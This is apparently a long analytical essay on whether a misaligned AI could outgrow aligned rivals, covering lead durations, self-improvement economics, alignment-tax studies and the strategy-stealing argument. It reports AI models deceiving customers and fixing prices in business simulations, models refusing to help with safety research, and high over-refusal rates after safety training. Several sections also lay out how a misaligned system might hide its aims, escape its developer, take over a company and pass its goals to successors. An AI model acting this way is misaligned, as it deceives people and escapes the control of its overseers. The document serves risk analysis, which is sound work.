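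A capable system also earns revenue, which buys more computing power to build a more capable one. Investors can start this cycle early, because they pay for expected success as well as current sales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside investment still funds most of the leading developers' spending. A developer with a reputation for being ahead can therefore raise money before its product earns any. A rival with rich backers can do the same, however, and Kokotajlo points out that a leader who keeps its innovations to itself gives up income that competitors may earn instead, while selling them lets others study and copy them.

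Each extra dollar spent on training also buys a smaller improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. This is roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, released 15 months later. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore be a little over a year behind if all else were equal.

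A developer that controls scarce inputs, especially advanced chips, electricity, data and skilled researchers, could keep its lead even if all its ideas leaked. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A developer that lacks chips therefore has trouble testing new ideas as well as training large models. But the leading developers buy from many of the same suppliers, who have good reason to keep several customers. Limits on supply can also hurt the leader. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and such cancellations could stop a leading developer from growing or a challenger from catching up.

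Finally, a leader can use its position against its rivals before they catch up. A leading company can lobby for regulations that are hard for newcomers to meet. A leading state can use sabotage or military attack against its rivals, but a state that is behind can do the same. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon would have a strong incentive to attack the rival's data centres.

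Nuclear weapons make dominance harder still. Rodriguez argues in a podcast summary that even a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the basic stakes, and that nobody can rehearse one against the real target. Such a strike on an arsenal of 300 warheads would leave 15. Rodriguez suggests that a cyberattack on the enemy's command networks may be the most plausible route. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from neutralising a nuclear deterrent, but they add that an unjustified fear of such an attack could still start a war.

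### Sudden and gradual growth

The disagreement about whether an early lead lasts began as one about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the hard takeoff that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described, one AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can control it or catch up. Its values then matter enormously, because people would have no second chance to get them right.

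Two well-known critics of this view also expect AI to bring very fast growth. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who did not dispute that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's, but asked how fast one system could grow "relative to the entire rest of the world". Christiano doubts that one project will suddenly leap ahead, but thinks an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI improving AI) is very likely. He expects AI to have changed the world considerably before then, and many projects to take part in the explosion.

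A simple calculation illustrates Hanson's question. A project with 1% of the world's AI capability needs about 6.6 more doublings than everyone else to hold half of it. If the project doubles its capability every month and the rest of the world doubles its own every year, this takes about seven months. If the project doubles every six months instead, reaching half takes more than six years, which gives others time to copy the project, join forces or pass laws. Christiano's argument against a single winner, as *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs it, is that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's and can fight back fairly effectively.

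Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual growth could still end in dominance. In the improved version of the argument, he suggests that a 30-year technological lead was often too short to conquer the world before the Industrial Revolution but has plausibly been long enough since. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a world that changes 10 to 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common, so one developer might start with one and keep it.

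In his review, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that the leader could probably keep its lead. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rival discovers 30 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If shared progress then speeds up everyone's research tenfold, the rival discovers 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months to catch up. The leader would need 900 secret ideas to remain three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shrink automatically as progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large part of that progress.

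Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible. If one corporation did 30% of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. He also accepted a commenter's point that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep, but he was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. Another commenter asked whether dominance depends on a lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and called his own model "a bit janky".

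Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but found this far less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism that its technology makes unusually effective, rather than through war.

The two sides have therefore moved closer together. Both can explain how one actor could come to dominate without a sudden jump in technology. They differ more on how much of the world's progress one actor will produce and keep secret, which people can measure, at least roughly, as it happens.

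### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Better AI would find better training methods, which would produce better AI on the same chips. This matters for leads because one company could carry out the whole process internally, whereas an explosion that depended on making more and better chips would involve suppliers and factories outside its control.

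Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for such an acceleration mathematically. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system of a given capability, so efficiency doubles when the same result takes half as much. Then they ask by what percentage the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%. This percentage is an elasticity, and it plays the same role as the power of x in the growth laws above:

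- Below 1, progress gradually slows unless people keep adding researchers, chips or other inputs.
- At exactly 1, it continues at a constant percentage rate.
- Above 1, it speeds up even with no additional inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Historical data put the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, among others, that found this for software. AI's own contribution to research would have to make up the difference. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can then be written as a product of three terms:

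return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

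In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is the best available figure. On this estimate, AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely exaggerated. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would mean only 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate they list, and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5, the threshold rises to 18%. The average since early 2025 may also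 understate the recent effect, since Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's contribution per point to be increasing.

Revenue could provide the rest of the feedback needed. An earlier model by Davidson and others, on which Cunningham and colleagues build, includes economic cycles in which revenue from better AI pays for more computing power and data. Progress then accelerates only if the combined strength of the research and economic cycles exceeds 1. On the central figures, the research cycle has a strength of about 0.6, so the economic cycles would have to contribute more than about 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic cycles to work more slowly than the research cycle.

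Developers' reports suggest that AI's contribution to AI development is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates more and more of this work to AI, but adds that fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies made these measurements themselves, and lines of code and computing power don't directly measure discoveries.

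Bottlenecks may stop an acceleration after it starts. Suppose training has two necessary stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that stage to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until something improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

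A shortage of computing power can also make better algorithms useless. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If two developers both have T = 10, but one has A = 10 and the other has A = 100, both reach a capability of 100. The second developer's tenfold lead in algorithms gives it no advantage until it gets more chips. Real algorithms are probably not this dependent on scale, but there is good evidence that many recent improvements work best in very large training runs.

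Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such obstacles will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because more agents and computing power bring more waste and repetition. In a note by two co-authors of Cunningham's paper, METR (2026) accepts that any of several bottlenecks could end an acceleration early, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

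A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become vastly better at optimising software and at mathematics, where it can check its answers easily, but improve much more slowly at politics, business or manufacturing. The leader would then have a huge advantage in some fields but only an ordinary advantage in the fields it needs to gain power. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, although a narrow system might also discover something that improves AI generally.

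### How long leads have lasted

Leads at the frontier have been short. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in seven weeks.

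The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company that replaces its own leading model stays ahead for longer. Some changes may also reflect noise in the scores. The table shows several models from Epoch AI's data up to mid-June 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release (2026) | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
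| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

The ranges for the first two models are almost identical, and even GLM-5.2's range overlaps with GPT-5.5 Pro's. The order was still changing in September. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, and Meta ranked third among developers.

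Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the average gap since January was four months, or 8 points. It had earlier estimated three months, or about 7 points. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, 8 points is worth about 3.4 times as much training compute.

The lag in months depends on the task and how one measures it. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

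These figures are strong evidence against the idea that any small lead in AI automatically becomes a large one. For years, leaders have had more revenue and better internal tools than their rivals, yet others have kept overtaking them. But the figures cover only published models, and a developer's unreleased systems could be further ahead. They also come from a period when AI research probably did not sustain its own acceleration. If that changes, even a seven-week lead could briefly matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could then produce large differences in power.

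### When the leader is a misaligned system

The mechanisms that extend a lead help aligned and misaligned systems alike. If one of ten systems is misaligned and its rank is random, it has a 10% chance of leading. Carelessness can raise that chance, as in the earlier example of a team that skipped some precautions and won 30% of its races. Any lasting gain in speed from neglecting alignment can raise it too. Without some link of this kind between misalignment and winning, faster growth doesn't make a misaligned winner more likely.

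Frequent changes of leader give a misaligned system more chances to be in front. If each of 17 successive leaders had an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 58%. Successive models from the same few companies are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Turnover also makes each lead less useful, because a system that leads for only weeks has little time to exploit its position.

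An aligned leader might let a brief chance to dominate its rivals pass, because its developer may not want to dominate anyone, or may think the attempt too risky or wrong. A misaligned system might have no such scruples, and might expect its developer to replace it soon, which would give it a reason to act quickly. If short periods of great superiority become common, this difference in willingness could matter more than a difference in speed. The misaligned system would still need a plan that works in the time it has.

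An intelligence explosion also makes the leading system harder to control. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country therefore gains no decisive advantage from winning the race if its own AI escapes its control. The same difficulty supports the claim that a misaligned system could outpace its aligned rivals, because the project furthest ahead may be the one where AI does most of the research and people have the least time to check it. A misaligned system in that position could try to give its successors the same aims, and it would inherit the project's lead without having to overtake the project.

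However, the company would own the chips, revenue and customers behind that lead, and it could switch the system off if it noticed what was happening. The system could benefit from them only while it appeared to be aligned, or after it had gained control of the company. Kokotajlo usually has the second case in mind. When he imagines a corporation taking over a government, he assumes that AI the corporation built or bought has already taken over the corporation.

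A misaligned system that escaped from its developer would keep its abilities but lose most of its computing power. If it had equally good algorithms but only a hundredth of the developer's training compute, the next system it trained would score about 30 points lower than the developer's next one, almost twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The escaped system could still do a lot of harm with its existing abilities, but it would probably fall behind unless it stole or earned a very large amount of computing power.

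## What alignment costs and how the cost compounds

A misaligned system that starts behind can overtake its aligned rivals only if it grows faster than they do for long enough. The usual reason to expect faster growth is the alignment tax, the performance, money or time a developer loses by making a system aligned. If the loss occurs only once, it hardly changes who wins. If it slows aligned systems down year after year, even a small tax could eventually put a misaligned rival ahead, though this may take several decades.

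### Four kinds of cost

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, separates three forms of the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model.
- A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and human feedback that alignment requires.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between training a raw model and having a version aligned enough to release. OpenAI accepted a delay of this general kind when it paused training in September 2026.

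Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to do as well as an unaligned one. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers for a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, but that includes the first answer, which the unaligned model has to write too.)

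A performance tax matters most to a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could lose such a company many customers in the long run. Delay matters most when the first system to reach some capability could decide the outcome. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. It rates methods for training existing AI to have human values as good on performance and fairly good on cost but late to arrive, though the delay would matter less if AI gained power gradually through the economy.

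A fourth disadvantage of alignment appears once the system is in use. An aligned system waits for people to approve important actions, and it refuses unlawful or harmful means. Suppose a task takes an AI system 50 minutes and includes five decisions that a person must approve, with a ten-minute wait for each. Waiting for approval doubles the total to 100 minutes. If a later system does the same work in five minutes but each approval still takes ten, the task takes 55 minutes instead of 5, or eleven times as long. Waiting therefore slows an aligned system by a larger factor as AI gets faster, unless people approve fewer decisions or get help from AI in making them.

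According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it. How far researchers have reduced it depends partly on how it is measured.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

Early results suggested that the alignment tax was small. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. The new model was worse at some translation and question answering, but OpenAI recovered most of the lost ability by mixing the original training text back in. Leike's rough guess is that the work cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. It took about nine months, though OpenAI could later do the same in three. On average, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so for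 many users the performance tax was negative. But Leike expected these methods to stop working on much more capable models.

Later tests on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, found a much higher tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained several of these models on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set of examples contained short refusals, and the other long reasoning about the request. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH500).

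| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After long-reasoning examples | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from, which averaged 40.8%. A model could also lose ability without becoming safer. In another model, LIMO32B, the long-reasoning examples reduced the science score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the rate of harmful answers stayed at about 30%.

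Much of this loss came from the training method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same kind of short refusals but froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to them. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters became about as safe as they would have with full retraining, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. They suggest that refusing harmful requests requires only a small change to a model, whereas full retraining changes much more. They did not test the models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

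*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the remedies it reviewed still left a slight loss. A newer method, described in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seems to remove most of that loss. At each training step, it compares the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning, and removes any part of the first that works against the second. On a set of mathematics, coding and knowledge tests, the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 73.4% to 73.8%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. A 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test.

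However, some of the loss in usefulness now took the form of wrongful refusals. The rate at which a model refused harmless requests that looked harmful rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning results appear to come from the version without the extra training, because the safety scores reported with them match that version's.

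An average can also hide a large loss on one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer some answers about company filings over others, with no safety content in the training. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting facts, 3.5 points at writing commands for other software, and 30 points at sorting questions into categories. Partway through training, strict scoring made accuracy at extracting facts appear to have fallen to 62%, but it was 99% when the scoring accepted "1" as well as "Item 1". Some of the alignment taxes that researchers report may therefore be changes in formatting.

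### What safety training costs agents

Alignment training can reduce performance far more in agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, than in models that answer single questions. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. One kind of defence training cut the share of 97 harmless tasks that Llama-3-8B completed from 86.6% to 63.9%, and cut Mistral-7B's share from 50.5% to 1.0%. A slightly newer Llama model with a different defence completed 85.6%, one point less than the undefended Llama-3-8B.

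The failures multiplied because the software running the agent treated each refusal as a temporary error and kept retrying until the agent ran out of steps. Even an agent that wrongly refuses at only 2% of steps would fail 64% of fifty-step tasks if it couldn't recover. The test was harsher than ordinary work, though, because Li and Zhao inserted suspicious-looking phrases into nearly a third of what the agents read.

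Safety training reduces an agent's ability much less when it also shows the agent how to carry on safely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer. Trained for ability alone, it completed 49.0% of ordinary tasks and avoided 6.7% of attacks. They then added examples of an agent refusing harmful tasks and examples of an agent avoiding a hazard, such as a fake login page, and finishing the job. With both kinds of examples, the agent completed 49.7% of tasks and avoided 66.3% of attacks. When they replaced the examples of avoiding hazards with more refusals, it avoided about as many attacks but completed only 43.2% of tasks. The attack figures somewhat overstate how well all these agents avoid attacks, since the test counts an attack as avoided even if the agent simply failed.

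*ToolHazard* (2026) reports that two small Qwen3 models improved at both resisting attacks and completing harmless tasks, and *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found no loss on harmless tasks. In a second paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), Li and Zhao argue that the tax comes from teaching agents to refuse, and that separate software should instead check whether each action stays within the user's permissions. They accept that these checks would add delays and sometimes block legitimate actions.

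Even a well-trained system will turn down some work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research at all.

### The price of scruples in a simulated business

Refusing to use dishonest means could put a system at a greater disadvantage than training does. A simulation built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives some evidence of this. In the simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. In a competitive version, several models run machines in the same place.

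TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a year with $8,017. It had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and in the competitive version of the test it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Andon Labs found no deception in its runs and less price-fixing. The comparison suggests that dishonesty was profitable, but Opus 4.8 also sent money to fraudulent suppliers, which was a failure of competence unrelated to its honesty.

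Later models don't fit a simple rule. Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiation, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 running its business alone, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. In the competitive version, where it colluded with rivals, it made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400. The simulation is a poor guide to long-term growth because a real company might lose the proceeds of a cartel to fines and lawsuits years later.

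### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose that aligned systems hold 99% of all resources and a misaligned system holds 1%. If aligned holdings grow at a continuous rate a, and the misaligned system's at a higher rate m, then after t years they are in the proportion 99e^(at) to e^(mt). They are equal when e^((m − a)t) = 99, which gives:

t = ln(99)/(m − a)

Holdings that double every T years grow at a rate of ln(2)/T, which is 0.693 a year for doubling every 12 months and 0.756 for doubling every 11 months. The difference is 0.063 and ln(99) is 4.595, so the misaligned system needs 4.595/0.063 = 73 years to reach parity. If it doubles its holdings every 6 months, parity takes 6.6 years, as in the earlier example of a project with 1% of the world's AI capability.

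| Misaligned system's starting share | Doubles every 11 months | Doubles every 9 months | Doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 110 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 73 years | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 35 years | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |

The time a misaligned system takes to overtake its aligned rivals depends much more on the difference in growth rates than on its starting share. Suppose the rivals' resources double every 12 months and the system starts with one hundredth as much. Starting with one tenth instead would halve the time, while doubling every 6 months instead of every 11 would cut it to one eleventh.

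The 73-year figure also can't be taken literally, because aligned holdings would have to double 73 times, growing by a factor of about 10 billion trillion. Limits on energy and materials would stop them long before then. In the six-month case, aligned holdings would only have to grow 99-fold and the misaligned system's about 9,800-fold. Such growth would still be extraordinary, but it is less far-fetched, so a large growth advantage is a more realistic danger than a small one lasting most of a century.

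### When a tax becomes slower growth

A one-time loss to aligned developers doesn't produce a lasting difference in growth. If they lose 20% of their holdings and then grow as fast as the misaligned system, its share rises from 1% to about 1.25% and stays there.

A recurring cost is more dangerous, especially when profits are thin. Suppose the misaligned system's business spends $80 for every $100 it earns and reinvests the remaining $20. An aligned competitor with 10% higher costs spends $88 and reinvests $12, so it grows 40% more slowly. If the aligned business doubles every 12 months, the misaligned one doubles about every 7, and parity takes ten years. But if customers pay 10% more for a system they can trust, the aligned business earns $110 and reinvests $22. It then grows faster, and the misaligned system's share shrinks. None of the studies above measured growth, so they don't show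 which case is more realistic.

The tax can also compound when AI helps build the next generation. Leike considers a case in which AI systems do the work of aligning a new model, and this work costs 1% as much as developing the model. Even if a 1,000% alignment tax made those systems eleven times as expensive to use, the work would cost only 11% as much. That is affordable unless the tax keeps rising with each generation. Suppose instead that each generation did research 5% less well than an unaligned one would, and passed that whole loss on to the next. The tenth generation would then be 40% behind.

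The parity calculation assumes that growth rates stay constant, that the two sides never trade with or steal from each other, and that aligned systems never copy whatever makes the misaligned one faster. Most importantly, it assumes that nobody intervenes. In the six-month case, the misaligned system would hold about 7% of all resources after three years and 24% after five, so rivals and governments would have time to act if they could tell who really controlled those resources. Confiscating 90% of the system's holdings once would delay parity by only 3.3 years, but a lasting restriction that slowed the system to its rivals' growth rate would prevent it.

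### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressure will tend to favour the wrong systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, repeats the argument with examples. It has roughly five premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another and compete.
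2. People copy and build on the successful ones, so the traits that made them successful spread.
3. Selfish traits, which expand AI's influence at people's expense, usually help a system to spread.
4. Competition between companies and between militaries pushes people to hand over more work and supervise it less, so they don't remove these traits.
5. If the resulting systems are more intelligent than people, people may lose control of their future.

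The first two premises describe today's market fairly well, but people do much of the selecting. Developers design models deliberately, test them and discard those they don't like. This is more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild, and breeders have made animals tamer. But developers and buyers can select only for what they notice, and what buyers choose isn't always good for them. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn of a "survival of the most addictive", in which the product people find hardest to put down wins.

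The third premise uses "selfish" very broadly. A system counts as selfish if it automates a job and leaves people unemployed, even if it has no concept of a person, or if it helps develop more intelligent AI that people understand less well. An aligned system could do either at its owner's request. The premise supports the fear that people will gradually lose influence to AI in general, but it doesn't show that misaligned systems will outgrow aligned ones.

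Alignment also gives a system an advantage by making it more useful. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that companies already have a strong incentive to pay for AI that does what its developer intends. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that alignment work could even make systems more capable overall, as it did for many InstructGPT users. But commercial incentives may not produce as much safety as society needs. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for everyone else, because others would suffer much of the harm.

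The fourth premise is most convincing for militaries, since a country that fears losing a war may not feel able to wait for a safer system. For companies, how convincing it is depends on how heavily customers, courts and regulators penalize carelessness.

Even if all five premises are true, they support the claim about a single misaligned system less than they might seem to. Selection would spread selfish traits across many systems over several generations. If it went far enough, few aligned systems would be left to outpace, and the danger would be closer to Christiano's worry about a flaw that all systems share.

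### What misalignment costs

Misalignment also has drawbacks, which can easily outweigh a small growth advantage. If a misaligned system would otherwise double its holdings every 11 months while aligned systems double theirs every 12, a drawback that slows its growth by about 8% removes the advantage. If it would otherwise double them every 6 months, the drawback would have to halve its growth rate.

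The first of these burdens is hiding. A system that must appear aligned has to do its assigned work, pass its tests and leave no evidence of other plans. It goes through the same safety training as an aligned system and waits for the same approvals, so it bears much of the alignment tax too. A careless developer's system can hide more easily because it gets little safety training and nobody looks closely at what it does. It can also trade lawfully, though its developer still owns the profits.

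A misaligned system that has escaped or been found out no longer has to hide its aims from its developer, but it loses lawful access to markets and computing power. It can't easily open a bank account, sign a contract or rent a data centre under its own name. It would need stolen accounts, human helpers or front companies, and the authorities could seize what it gained through them. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters. They have people in mind, but the same checks would hinder an escaped AI. But a misaligned system could also make money from fraud and theft, which aligned systems would refuse to commit.

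A misaligned system also faces an alignment problem if it tries to become much more capable. It can add workers by copying itself, but to get more capable ones it must modify itself or train a successor, and the result may not share its aims. If each new generation had a 90% chance of keeping those aims, the chance of their surviving ten generations would be about 35%. A system with simple aims might find them easier to preserve than people find it to align AI, and it could use any alignment research people had published. If the problem were still unsolved, the system could delay improving itself and risk falling behind, or proceed and risk handing its resources to a successor with different aims.

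## Whether aligned systems can match a misaligned system's strategies

A misaligned system could gain power by earning money, buying computing power, winning allies and improving its own methods. Aligned systems can do most of these things too. If they do them equally well, a misaligned system that starts with 1% of the world's resources should still have about 1% later, and the claim fails at its third premise. The best argument for expecting this comes from a theorem about games, and most of the doubts are about how far the real world differs from the game.

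### The symmetry argument

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved the theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a prize. Each player's share depends on the actions chosen and may also depend on a fact that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares, and no player has a built-in advantage.

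Suppose that 100 companies of equal size must each invest in either mining or chip-making, without knowing which will pay. The companies that choose the right industry split the prize equally. If none of them chooses it, all 100 split the prize. A misaligned AI runs one company and tosses a coin to decide, while aligned AIs run the other 99. If all 99 choose mining and only chip-making pays, the misaligned company has a 50% chance of being alone in the right industry, so it can expect about half of the prize. If each of the 99 tosses its own coin instead, all 100 companies are in the same position, so each can expect exactly 1% of the prize, whichever industry pays.

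Taylor's theorem generalises this. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average. It does this by splitting into k − 1 groups, each as large as the remaining minority, and each group picks its actions with the same probabilities as the minority does. By symmetry, every group can expect the same share as the minority, which therefore gets at most 1/k on average. With k = 100, the coalition can expect at least 99% of the prize.

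A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which the prize goes to whoever chooses the most popular action. If there are a thousand possible actions and the majority picks one at random for all its members, an outsider has a one in a thousand chance of choosing the same one. The argument therefore applies only while aligned systems are the majority. A commenter also pointed out that in some games, even a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can't get more than half of the prize.

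The majority also needs to know the minority's strategy and be able to copy it. Taylor notes that in the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on location. A misaligned system beside a hydroelectric dam might grow by buying cheap power, which an aligned group in a crowded city can't do. The group would have to copy the general method, perhaps "buy whatever is cheap here", and Taylor leaves open how it could infer such a method from its rival's actions.

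### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano applies the theorem to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, by symmetry they should together end up with 99% of the influence.

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as Hex, where an extra piece on the board never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then "steal" that strategy by copying it.

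Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it. Money and computing power are flexible, while a factory that can only make paperclips is not. The distinction matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a misaligned AI might. Suppose a misaligned AI sets up a trust that must spend its income on paperclips forever. People can set up an equally rich trust and leave its purpose open, but they then have to keep anyone else from taking control of it before they decide.

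Christiano finds the assumption plausible mainly because most ways of gaining resources don't depend on what one wants them for. An aligned AI can make the same investments as a misaligned one and pay the profits to its owner. He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it can fail. But he considers it a good enough approximation to start from, and treats each failure as a separate risk. The assumption also gives alignment research an easier target, because an AI would not have to know what people ultimately value as long as it helped them to gain influence and stay in control of it.

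In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that people use the name for two claims. One is that people can gain as much flexible influence as a misaligned AI of the same size. The other adds that the result would then be acceptable, which doesn't follow, since people could hold 99% of the influence and waste it. Wei Dai also thought that Christiano was describing a goal more than an assumption, and that the goal was worth pursuing only if it wasn't too hard and would get people most of what they want. Otherwise, they might do better to work on coordination between governments. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal.

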